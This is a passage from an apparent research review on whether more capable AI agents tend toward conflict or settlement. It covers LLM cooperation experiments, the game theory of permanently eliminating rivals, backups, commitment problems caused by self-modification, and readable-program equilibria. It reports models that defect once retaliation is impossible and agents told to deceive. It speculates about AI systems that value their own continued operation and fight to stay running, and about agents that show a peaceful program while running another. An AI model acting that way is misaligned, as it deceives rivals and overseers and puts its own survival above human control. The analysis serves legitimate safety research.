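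A model's average cooperation rate doesn't show why it cooperates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may simply not have reasoned that its opponent couldn't retaliate after the last round.

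In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had each model write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a long Prisoner's Dilemma. In a simulated population of 12, more successful attitudes then spread until one took over. If all three did equally well, aggression would win a third of the time. It won 4 percent of the time for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2 percent for its successor, Sonnet 4.6. The figure fell from 14 percent for GPT-4o to 2 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini.

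These percentages measure how well aggression works, since the models wrote aggressive strategies only on request. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies almost never cooperated, so they provoked retaliation and earned little. Aggression won more often when the models criticised and rewrote their own strategies, rising from 2 to 23 percent for Sonnet 4.6. This rise doesn't show that skill leads to conflict, because Sonnet 4.6 made aggression more profitable mostly by making its "aggressive" strategies much more cooperative. The gap between their cooperation rate and that of the cooperative strategies shrank from 56 points to 16.

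### Other differences between old and new models

A newer model usually differs from its predecessor in safety training as well as ability. If GPT-5.4 Mini cooperates more than GPT-4o, that may be because its developer trained it to be more cooperative, and a developer with other priorities could build an equally able model that cooperates less. Comparing a model before and after safety training would help separate the two effects, but outside researchers rarely have access to both versions.

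Affonso found that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability. *Not a Monolith* (2026) found wide gaps among Chinese developers. Aggressive strategies from Qwen3-Max never cooperated with other aggressive strategies, while those from GLM-5.1 did so 28 percent of the time. Large gaps between models also appeared in Chupilkin's attack-or-wait game and in Masumori and Ikegami's starvation trials. Comparing an old model from one company with a new one from another therefore provides only weak evidence about the effect of capability.

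Some apparent differences in aggression are differences in how well models follow instructions. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for the group when told to exploit others. But Mistral 7B, one of the weaker models, looked safer because it ignored the instruction, writing almost the same strategies whether told to exploit others or to help the group. The researchers also dropped strategies that the weaker models could not turn into working code, which probably left those models with simpler ones. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, held up best in the public goods game.

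Simple games can also hide differences between models that already score the maximum. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), three models cooperated in nearly 100 percent of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds regardless of how much history they were given, so the game cannot show whether those three differ from one another. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate, by contrast, fell from 87 percent with no history to 25 percent with 80 rounds of it. Small samples also make comparisons less reliable. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models cooperated when answering directly while an 8-billion-parameter model defected, but it tested only one model that small.

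### The case for conflict and the case for settlement

The best argument that capability favours conflict is that many attacks do not happen today because agents cannot carry them out. As agents improve, more attacks become worth trying, including ones that leave the victim unable to respond. The recent models in CoopEval readily defect when defection pays and they are instructed to pursue their own points, and Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating as soon as retaliation became impossible. Competition could add to the pressure towards conflict. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, users copied whichever model and instructions earned the most. In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over, and in the public goods game the agents achieved only 4 percent of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 65 percent in groups of four.

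The best argument for settlement is that fighting wastes resources, so there is usually some division that both sides prefer to a fight, and more capable agents should be better at finding it. Suppose two agents dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a fight, and each loses 10 by fighting, whether it wins or not. Each expects 40 from fighting, so any split that gives each more than 40 is better for both. GovSim and CoopEval fit this argument, since the weaker models often failed to find arrangements that would have left everyone better off.

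In the same example, if better weapons reduce each agent's loss from fighting from 10 to 2, each expects 48 from a fight, and only splits that give each agent between 48 and 52 remain acceptable to both. Less overconfidence is then enough to prevent a deal. No split satisfies both agents if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 104 percent, compared with 120 percent when each loses 10. Progress in attacking therefore makes peace more fragile unless agents also get better at judging their chances. Even a deal that both prefer to fighting can fail if one side cannot trust the other to keep it, a problem that later sections discuss.

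The evidence so far favours neither argument as a general rule. It better fits the idea that stronger models respond more closely to payoffs and to what their partners do. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also found that reasoning models relied more on their partner's strategy than earlier models did. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in the last round is an exception.

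### What a convincing trend would look like

A useful study would compare at least four successive models of similar size from each of several developers. One developer is not enough, because even if capability made no difference, four attack rates would rise at every step about one time in 24 by chance. Researchers would measure the three skills separately, for example by testing how often a model succeeds when ordered to attack, whether it can tell which attacks would benefit it, and whether the deals it makes last. They would then measure how often each model attacks without being told to, in games where no model scores 0 or 100 percent.

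Attack rates would support the claim that capability favours conflict only if they rose from one model generation to the next even where a workable peaceful deal paid more than fighting. They would support the claim that capability favours settlement only if they fell even where an attack would succeed and nobody enforced agreements, and if the agents were reaching deals rather than just refusing to fight. Either trend should also appear in versions of the models without safety training. If attacks instead rose where they paid and fell where they did not, capability would have made the agents better at following incentives, and whether they fought would depend on the situations people put them in.

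## How permanent elimination and long horizons change the incentive to attack

In DeepMind's apple game, an agent that took two hits soon came back and resumed gathering. A conquered state, or an AI system whose files and hardware a rival has destroyed, may never come back. An attacker benefits from removing a rival in the later rounds that the rival would have shared, so the benefit depends on how long the rival stays away and how much the attacker values the future. Valuing the future more can therefore encourage an attack that eliminates the victim permanently, even though it can discourage one that leaves the victim able to retaliate.

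### How the threat of retaliation keeps the peace

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, and let the same two agents play it round after round with no fixed end. Each cooperates until the other defects, and after that it defects forever. For an agent with discount factor γ, continued cooperation brings 3 in every round, which is worth

3 / (1 − γ)

If the agent defects, it gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth

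4 + γ / (1 − γ)

A betrayal gains one point today and loses two points in every later round, so only a very impatient agent, with γ below one third, would find it worthwhile. If the victim retaliates for only one round and then forgives, agents must be more patient, with γ at least one half, for cooperating to be at least as good as betraying.

The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the game continues. An agent that values present and future rewards equally, but thinks each round has a 10 percent chance of being the last, should act as if γ were 0.9.

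The threat makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because if both agents always defect, neither can do better by being the only one to change, however patient it is.

Retaliation also requires memory, which the apple-gathering agents of Leibo and colleagues lacked. Since a rival could not remember an attack, the prospect of retaliation could not restrain a patient attacker. Removing a rival still brought a delayed reward, which fits the finding that agents fired more when they were more patient and when removals lasted longer.

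A known last round removes the threat of punishment even for agents with perfect memories. If two agents know that the game ends after round ten, neither can punish a defection in round ten, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can then change round ten, so they defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it is the usual explanation for results like Chupilkin's, in which every game with a known end led to war.

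### When the loser disappears

Now suppose that two agents each earn 3 per round in peace, and that either can start a war which eliminates one of them. The winner takes over the whole supply and earns 6 per round from then on. The attacker wins with a probability of 0.6, and the war costs each side 10, once. Attacking is worth

0.6 × 6 / (1 − γ) − 10

and peace is worth 3 / (1 − γ), as before. The table compares peace with a betrayal that the victim survives and with a war that the loser does not.

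| Discount factor | Peace | Betrayal, victim retaliates forever | War, loser disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 4.25 | −5.5 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 13 | 26 |
| 0.94 | 50 | 19.7 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 103 | 350 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 1,003 | 3,590 |

Greater patience makes betrayal less attractive when the victim can retaliate. But if the loser is permanently eliminated, attacking becomes the better choice once the discount factor exceeds 0.94 (at 0.94, a reward eleven rounds away counts about half as much as an immediate one). This is because the war reduces the attacker's payoff by a fixed 10, while the average gain of 0.6 per round keeps adding up.

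*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) shows that war can happen even without the mistakes, secrets or irrationality that people usually blame for it. This can happen when doing better than an opponent today also means doing better tomorrow. Both sides would gain in the short run by settling, but they would give up the chance of a permanent advantage, which is worth more to a side that cares more about the future.

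The war in the example is still wasteful. At a discount factor of 0.99, the defender's expected payoff from war is 230, which brings the two sides' total to 580, compared with 600 in peace. The defender would do better to give the attacker between 50 and 70 not to attack. The next section considers whether such a deal can hold.

The result also depends on the attacker's advantage. With even odds, an attacker gets an average of 3 per round, the same as under peace, and the war also reduces its total payoff by 10, so attacking isn't worthwhile however patient the agent is. If the 0.6 chance of winning comes from striking first, both agents have the same opportunity. Suppose they decide once, simultaneously, whether to strike, and each has an even chance of winning if both do. One agent's payoffs are then as follows.

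| What happens | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither strikes | 30 | 300 |
| It strikes alone | 26 | 350 |
| Both strike | 20 | 290 |
| Only the other strikes | 14 | 230 |

The payoffs in the middle column form a Stag Hunt, in which fear is the only reason to attack. An agent should strike if it thinks the probability that the other will strike is above 40 percent. The right-hand column has the same weapons and odds but a longer horizon, and its payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent now does better to strike whatever it expects the other to do, so greed is a reason to attack as well as fear. The threat of later retaliation can't deter an attack because the war eliminates the agent that would retaliate.

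### What people do when the winner takes everything

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested this logic on people, using a model in which war can pay even between equals. The difference is that peace costs something. Each side has to keep paying for arms to protect its share, whereas a winner with no rival left can stop. Let *A* be the two sides' combined spending on arms per round and *D* the amount that a war destroys. War is the better choice when the discount factor exceeds

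*D* / (*A* + *D*)

In the experiment, *A* was 60 points and *D* was 30, which gives a threshold of one third. Patience above this threshold favours war. The threshold for retaliation in the Prisoner's Dilemma also happens to be one third, but patience above it makes peace possible in that game.

The players were 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They chose between "split" and "flip", and the instructions did not mention war. If both players split, each earned 20 points per round until the match ended. If either flipped, a computer picked a winner at random. The winner earned 40 points in that round and 100 in every later one, while the other player lost 30 points and then earned nothing. The researchers varied the chance that a match would continue after each round.

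| Chance of another round | Expected points from peace | Expected points from conflict | Players who chose conflict | Matches settled peacefully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The jump from 27 to 63 percent is large and appeared in all three sessions. The rise from 63 to 66 percent is small enough to be chance, so the experiment shows that having a future makes conflict more attractive, but not that lengthening that future always does. A third of the players still chose peace when conflict would have nearly doubled their expected earnings. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some players disliked risk, which is plausible when half of those who fight end up with a loss.

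The players made one choice per match. If both split in the first round, the split applied to every later round, so neither had to maintain an armed peace or decide again whether to trust the other. The experiment therefore tests whether people respond to the value of eliminating a rival, but it provides little evidence about how long a real truce would last.

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, found a similar effect in a bargaining game. One player offered the other a share of a resource, and a rejected offer led to a costly lottery for permanent ownership. The player making the offers had a 30 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and 70 percent in later rounds, which gave the other player a reason to fight early. Once players had some experience, they rejected 63 percent of first offers when the probability of another round was 70 percent and 51 percent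 when it was 30 percent, though that difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer among offers of at least half the resource, where the rejection rates were 61 and 45 percent respectively. But the bargaining model predicts no rejections when another round is unlikely, so much of the fighting had some other cause.

*The Costs of Conflict*, a reply to McBride and Skaperdas, objects that their model keeps the damage from war fixed however heavily the two sides arm, and argues that cooperation becomes more likely if heavier weapons do more damage. In the formula, doubling the spending on arms from 60 to 120 lowers the threshold for war from one third to one fifth if a war still destroys 30 points. If the damage doubles too, the threshold stays at one third, and if damage grows faster than spending, arming makes war less attractive. For AI systems, the effect of arming would depend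 on the means of attack, because a cyberattack that captures a rival's servers intact leaves far more for the winner than one that destroys them.

### When anarchy lasts

Many anarchic systems have lasted a long time, although the elimination example might suggest that patient agents without a ruler always fight until one is left. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's examples include international politics, the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago, miners facing claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females. His *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) argues that anarchy can be a stable system in which each contestant divides its effort between producing and fighting, but that it lasts only if two conditions hold.

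One condition for a lasting balance is that fighting must not be too decisive. In Hirshleifer's model, the ratio of the two sides' shares of the contested resources equals the ratio of their fighting efforts raised to a power, *m*. A side that puts in twice as much effort as the other gets about 59 percent of the resources if *m* is 0.5, 67 percent if it is 1, and 89 percent if it is 3. When *m* is low, each additional unit of fighting brings in less than the one before, so both sides have reason to go on producing. A small lead brings a large gain when *m* is above 1, and the balance can collapse.

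The other condition is that everyone's income must stay above the minimum needed to survive. If either condition fails, anarchy may turn into a hierarchy under the winner, or into what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. Fish in the open sea live this way because their food moves too much for a territory to be worth guarding. The war in the elimination example fails both conditions, because the winner takes everything and the loser has nothing to live on. In the apple game, by contrast, a removed agent always returned with its abilities intact, so neither agent could turn one victory into a lasting lead.

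Anarchy may be more stable when the contestants are groups. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, changed Hirshleifer's model so that each member of a group decides how hard to fight. Members are tempted to leave the fighting to one another, which reduces the group's effort and keeps the system stable even when *m* is above 1. A team of AI agents running on copies of one program and pursuing a shared goal might not face this temptation, in which case it would behave more like Hirshleifer's single contestant.

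Economists have studied the same problem among companies, which can't sign an enforceable contract to keep prices high but can drive each other out of business. In the 1820s, for example, Cornelius Vanderbilt's steamboat line between New Jersey and Manhattan cut its fare to zero and added a free dinner, and the competing line collapsed. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) analyses firms whose financial strength rises and falls at random. A firm that is stronger than its rival has a better than even chance of surviving a price war, and the survivor gets a monopoly. If the stronger firm waits, the rival may overtake it and start the war itself. Wiseman proves that under certain conditions, including that no new firms can enter, sufficiently patient firms begin a price war almost at once and continue until at most one is left.

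In another of Wiseman's examples, neither of two firms gains by driving the other out. The firms are at opposite ends of a market, each best placed to serve its own half, and together they can earn twice as much as either could alone. Similarly, an attacker in the river-cleaning game described earlier gained little by disabling rivals whose work kept the apples growing. Two AI systems that compete for the same chips have more to gain from each other's removal than two that do different work and trade the results.

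### Fear of losing everything

The elimination example compares only average rewards, so a 60 percent chance of earning 6 per round ranks above a certain 3, even though 40 percent of attackers are wiped out. Many agents would not value the gamble that way. Attacking can be worthwhile only if the attacker values the winner's income at more than 5 per round, since 0.6 times 5 is 3. An agent that already has most of what it needs might value an income of 6 only one and a half times as much as an income of 3, which puts its value at 4.5. For that agent, attacking is a mistake at every discount factor.

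Fear can also favour attack. Imagine an agent that cares only about being alive in the distant future and that, in peacetime, has a 1 percent chance per round of dying in a surprise attack. After 51 rounds, its chance of survival has fallen just below 60 percent. If starting a war now gives it a 60 percent chance of being safe forever, an agent that looks at least that far ahead is more likely to survive by attacking, even if it has no use for its rival's resources. This is close to Mearsheimer's argument for offensive realism.

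The argument depends on the winner being safe afterwards. If other dangers remain, or if the war creates new enemies, the chance of survival after a victory also shrinks every round, and the case for attacking weakens. The argument depends just as much on the 1 percent risk. At a tenth of that risk, the agent would have to look more than 500 rounds ahead before war became the safer choice. Anything that lets agents verify one another's intentions, or makes surprise attacks harder, means they would have to look further ahead before fear became a reason to attack.

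### Retaliation by a beaten side

Elimination removes the threat of retaliation only if the victim cannot strike back while it is being destroyed or afterwards. During the Cold War, both superpowers kept nuclear missiles on submarines so that some would survive a surprise attack. The same idea can be added to the example by supposing that the loser's surviving forces destroy the winner with probability *s*. The attacker then enjoys the prize with a probability of 0.6 × (1 − *s*), and attacking is worth

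0.6 × (1 − *s*) × 6 / (1 − γ) − 10

If *s* is one sixth, the attacker's average income falls to 3 per round, the same as in peace, and the losses from fighting make attacking worse than peace. A one-in-six chance of destroying the winner is therefore enough to deter an attack, however patient the attacker is.

Retaliation that hurts the winner without eliminating it is a less dependable deterrent. At a discount factor of 0.99, the attacker expects to gain 50 points by going to war, so the loser's surviving forces would have to inflict about 83 points of damage on the winner to cancel the gain. At 0.999, they would have to inflict about 983. A more patient attacker can absorb a single loss more easily, but it loses more if it is eliminated because it places more value on its future.

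Companies can be in a similar position. In *Firms not only produce and collude…. They kill each other…*, Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda find that, apart from some special cases, two very patient firms can sustain only output levels at which neither can ruin the other without also ruining itself. At other levels, the chance of permanent monopoly profits outweighs any temporary loss a firm would take to ruin its rival.

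Surviving forces deter an attack only if the attacker knows about them and expects the loser to use them. But the loser may gain nothing by retaliating, since it is about to disappear either way. An AI system could in principle run a retaliation program that needs no further decision, but a false alarm could also trigger it, and if the program eliminated the supposed attacker, nobody could correct the mistake.

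### Third parties

With more than two agents, an attacker must also consider what the others will do. If they help the victim and lower the attacker's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.5 or less, the war in the example is no longer worthwhile. Niou and Ordeshook's *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* models states under anarchy to examine when the balance of power and collective security can keep all of them sovereign. Waltz's defensive realism relies on a similar mechanism.

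Third parties can discourage attacks without joining the war. Suppose three agents earn 3 each, and the two survivors of any war split the supply equally. Eliminating one rival then raises the attacker's income only to 4.5, less than the 5 it needs. Beviá and colleagues describe a harsher version, in which three firms avoid war because any two survivors would compete ruthlessly. Wiseman finds that potential newcomers can also give existing firms a reason to keep each other in business, since a newcomer might risk a price war against one firm but not against several.

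A sufficiently patient attacker can avoid having to share by eliminating both rivals, one after the other. If it has a 60 percent chance of winning each war, it has a 36 percent chance of winning both and earning 9 per round afterward, for an expected 3.24 per round. Because it fights the second war only if it wins the first, the expected payoff lost to fighting is 16. Attacking both is worthwhile when the discount factor exceeds 0.985, compared with 0.94 when there was only one rival. This assumes that the third agent stays out of the first war, but an agent that foresees being attacked next has a strong incentive to help the first victim.

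*War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion for a network of countries whose military strength changes over time. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and soon spreads through the network. If they are less patient, peace is easier to sustain when they are equally strong or when some mechanism preserves the existing inequality. Adding countries has no consistent effect, so the model gives no general reason to think a world with many AI systems is safer or more dangerous than a world with two.

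### Copies and backups

Unlike a state, an AI system can be copied. A rival that destroys one copy has not eliminated the system if its owner has stored another elsewhere that can take over.

Suppose that both agents in the two-agent example have backups, and that the loser of a war returns after *T* rounds with its old income. For those *T* rounds, an attacker gains 3 extra per round if it wins and loses 3 per round if it is beaten. With a 60 percent chance of winning, its average gain is 0.6 per round. Over 16 rounds it gains at most 9.6 on average, less than the war's cost of 10. If defeated agents can return within 16 rounds, then no attacker profits on average from the war, however patient it is. The returning agent can also retaliate, which restores the threat that sustains cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

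Backups can make war more likely if only one side has them. If the attacker can return ten rounds after a defeat but its victim cannot, the attacker gains about 158 by going to war at a discount factor of 0.99, roughly three times the 50 it would gain if neither had backups. The attacker has much less to lose, and the prize is unchanged. Rivals might also hunt for each other's copies before attacking, and a hidden copy does not deter an attacker that does not know about it.

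A stored copy of an AI system does nothing until someone runs it. If the winner controls the computers, the accounts and the electricity, the loser may stay eliminated even though its weights survive on a disk. Wiseman mentions American railways of the 1880s that could not drive each other out of business because the courts relieved bankrupt railways of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to attract traffic. Those railways depended on an outside authority willing to keep them running. Similarly, an AI system's backups would protect it best if its owner, a court or a government could put it back to work, and in that case the systems would not be in complete anarchy.

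Backups also matter less to an agent that values its own continued operation rather than the completion of its task. Such an agent might not regard a restored copy as itself, so it might fight as hard as it would without a backup.

### Which way games without elimination are biased

A game in which beaten agents always return will understate the incentive to attack if the real agents are patient, the winner can keep what it takes, and the loser can't return or leave behind anyone who will punish the attacker. This bias is most likely to affect peaceful results from repeated games, such as those in CoopEval. More patient players should cooperate more readily in repeated games without elimination but attack more readily when elimination is possible, so testing patience only without elimination could mislead researchers about whether it raises or lowers the incentive to attack.

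Chupilkin's game is biased towards peace in a different way, because it ends at the first attack and a successful attacker collects its payoff only once. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and rewards that add up over time, an agent facing a peaceful opponent does better by not attacking whenever the discount factor is above one quarter. If a successful attacker went on earning 4 in every later round, attacking would be better at any discount factor.

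A game with only temporary removal can also exaggerate how often agents would skirmish. In the apple game, an agent that loses a shootout misses a few apples and then returns, so it risks little by attacking carelessly. If losing meant permanent elimination, agents that were unsure of winning would have reason to keep their distance. The exaggeration is likely when agents are evenly matched, fear losing more than they value winning, or face rivals whose surviving forces could destroy them.

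For agents with short horizons, permanent elimination does little to raise or lower the incentive to attack. A system whose task ends tonight gains almost nothing from a rival's absence next year. Neither Masumori and Ikegami's starvation trials nor the apple game shows what patient agents do when they can remove a rival for good. Elimination was permanent in the starvation trials, but the agents had almost no future, and the apple game had patient agents but only temporary removal.

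A rule that beaten agents never return would not by itself close this gap for agents that learn by trial and error. In training, an agent eliminated in one game starts the next with its network intact, and over thousands of games it can learn which fights to avoid. A deployed system that a rival permanently eliminates cannot learn from the loss, so it would have to judge the danger correctly beforehand, from reasoning or from experience in settings where losing was not final.

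## How self-modification affects promises and shifts in power

In the elimination example, war leaves the two sides with a combined 580 points and peace leaves them with 600, so some deal should make both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats the failure to reach such a deal as the central puzzle about war. He argues that anarchy, the lack of a police force over states, explains why they can fight but not why they fail to agree on a settlement that would spare both sides the losses of fighting.

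His model shows which deals are possible. In the example, the two sides divide 6 points each round, and the stronger side wins a war with probability 0.6, whichever side starts it. Each side loses 10 points by fighting. At a discount factor of 0.99, war is then worth 350 points to the stronger side and 230 to the weaker. One point per round forever is worth 100, so the stronger side prefers any share above 3.5 points per round to war, and the weaker side any share above 2.3. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives the stronger side between 3.5 and 3.7 points to war.

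The range is narrow because both sides are patient. At a discount factor of 0.99, a single loss of 10 is equivalent to losing 0.1 points per round. At 0.9, it is equivalent to losing 1 point per round, and the range widens to run from 2.6 to 4.6.

### Why the two sides may not reach a deal

One obstacle is private information. Each side may know things about its own strength that the other does not, and have a reason to lie about them. If both are overconfident, there may be no split that satisfies both, and talking may not correct their estimates. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Fearon argues that Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their army, and that Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan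 less likely to work. An AI system that has found a flaw in a rival's defences would have the same problem, because proving the flaw exists would help the rival fix it.

Another possible obstacle is a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Fearon doubts that this causes many wars, because the parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war. A lottery with the same odds as the war gives each side the same chance of the whole prize without the damage from fighting. In the example, the lottery would be worth 360 to the stronger side and 240 to the weaker, 10 more than war for each. But the loser may refuse to hand over the prize.

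That is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side could not be trusted to keep it later. An advantage for whoever strikes first can cause this even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. If the 0.6 chance of winning went to whichever side attacked first, each would need at least 3.5 points per round to hold back, but there are only 6 to share.

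A coming change in relative strength creates the same kind of problem, and self-modification could make such changes much faster.

### A rival that is about to become stronger

Fearon and Powell wrote about states, whose relative strength usually shifts over years as economies grow and armies rearm. An AI system that can rewrite its code, retrain itself or build its successor might change much faster. For example, the weaker side might be about to install an upgrade that will cut the stronger side's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.2, starting next round.

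War now is still worth 350 to the stronger side. A war next round would be worth only 0.2 × 600 − 10, or 110. To prevent an attack, the rising side can give up all 6 points this round. But once it has the upgrade, it has no reason to concede more than its rival could get by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most

6 + 0.99 × 110 ≈ 115

to the stronger side, so it attacks. A permanent split of 3.6 and 2.4 would have been better for both, since it is worth 360 and 240. But after the upgrade the rising side could get 470 by fighting, so nobody would expect it to go on accepting 240.

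This calculation assumes that the rising side drives the hardest possible bargain later. In Powell's version, it can be more generous, as long as it keeps at least as much as it could win by fighting. That leaves up to 130 for its rival from the next round on, and peace is then worth about 135. The table shows how small a change is enough to cause a war.

| Stronger side's chance of winning next round | Peace, if the rising side concedes only what war would yield | Peace, on the most generous credible terms | War now |
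|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (no change) | 353 | 372 | 350 |
| 0.58 | 341 | 360 | 350 |
| 0.55 | 323 | 343 | 350 |
| 0.2 | 115 | 135 | 350 |

A fall of five percentage points makes war the better choice whatever the rising side promises. Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows, from one round to the next, by more than both sides together save by not fighting. With the upgrade, the increase is about 235 and the saving is 20.

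The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the stronger side's chances fell from 0.6 to 0.2 in equal steps, peace would be possible only if the fall took roughly 70 to 100 rounds, depending on how generous the rising side was. The rising side can hand over at most 6 points a round, so it can compensate its rival for a slow decline but not for a sudden one. Even on the most generous terms, a one in ten chance that the upgrade arrives next round is enough to make attacking the better choice for the stronger side.

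In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion. He applies this to 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone knew that once it was stronger it would be drawn into pressing its advantage. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk a world war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

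Self-modification also creates a difficulty that Fearon's model leaves out, because the parties in it never change their goals. An AI system might sincerely promise restraint, but its next version might not care about the promise. Its past conduct would then be a poorer guide, since the record describes an earlier version. Reputation worked badly even for language models whose weights did not change. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, models that played the same partner repeatedly achieved 59 percent of the possible gains from cooperation. When they met a new partner each round and saw that partner's record, they achieved 32 percent. When the record also covered the partner's earlier partners, they achieved 23 percent.

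An upgrade does not always cause this problem. If both systems improve at the same pace, their chances of winning stay at 0.6 and 0.4. A rival that doesn't know about an upgrade has no reason to attack, but one that suspects secret upgrades might attack a system that had planned none. Fearon also notes that a rising state can gain by giving away part of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. An AI system could similarly delay or share an upgrade, but it would have to convince its rival that it had done so.

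### Programs that read each other

An agent that can rewrite its own code could also make its promises more believable by rewriting itself so that it will keep an agreement, then showing its rival the result. Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the basic theory in 2004, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends it. In this setup, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program receives the other's code before it acts.

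In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose each player submits a program to play for them. One possible program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is stable without any threat of later retaliation. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

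Comparing code in this way is fragile, because an extra blank line can turn cooperation into defection. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues found a sturdier method, in which a program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Nobody can exploit this program, since a valid proof guarantees that the other side cooperates.

It is harder to see what happens when the program meets a copy of itself. Each copy will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to go round in a circle. The argument that they do cooperate has five steps:

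1. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate.
2. If a proof of P exists, each copy will find it and cooperate, so P will be true.
3. Anyone can check step 2 by reading the code, so the proof system that the programs use can itself prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove this sentence can also prove P.
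5. A proof of P therefore exists. Each copy finds it, and both cooperate.

A real program can't search forever, but Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the result still holds if the program looks only for proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough. The method also works with differently written programs whenever each can prove the necessary facts about the other.

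Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Duclaux and colleagues analysed a set of eight programs, including some that always cooperate, always defect or search for proofs. Some equilibria had full cooperation, one had partial cooperation, and others had none. They then simulated populations in which programs that scored higher became more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. When they changed an assumption about an unsolved question, how long certain proofs are, about 96 percent of the sampled populations did.

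### What language models do with readable programs

Searching for these proofs is too slow in practice, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out the programs' behavior mathematically instead of running them. To use a rival's code, agents need a quicker way to understand it, and for a long time they had none. In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, analysis worked so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored the code and played at random.

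Language models are much better at predicting what a program will do from its code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code. Models made more mistakes about strategies that involved chance.

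Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents running on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. Before writing each new program, an agent could study its rival's previous one, and the programs could read each other's code as they ran. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types spread, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game where players collect coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their score took over.

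The first programs in this experiment read each other's code the most. Code reading then fell sharply as agents based their strategies on what had already happened. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple rules that rewarded cooperation and punished defection. Retaliation can support cooperation in that game without any readable code, so the result gives little evidence about whether transparency would help two agents that meet only once.

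*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) provides a better test because the recipient cannot retaliate. One player decides whether to split 60 units or keep them all, after seeing a written description of how the other player would decide in its place. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' descriptions and applied the decider's strategy. Glass matched nine strategies against each other in both roles. The strategy that shared only with those that would share with it came first. Always sharing came eighth. Always taking came last because only the strategy that always shared would share with it. Two other models, applying the same descriptions, agreed with Claude on more than 96 percent of the decisions.

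If two strategies each share only with a partner that shares, their rules are satisfied whether both share or both take. Claude, which interpreted the strategies, chose sharing. Glass points out that the strategies did not determine this choice, so two rivals that each used their own interpreter might not end up sharing.

### Swapped code and unreadable networks

In all these games, the organisers' software guarantees that each side runs the same program the other side read. A real agent could show its rival a peaceful program and then run a different one.

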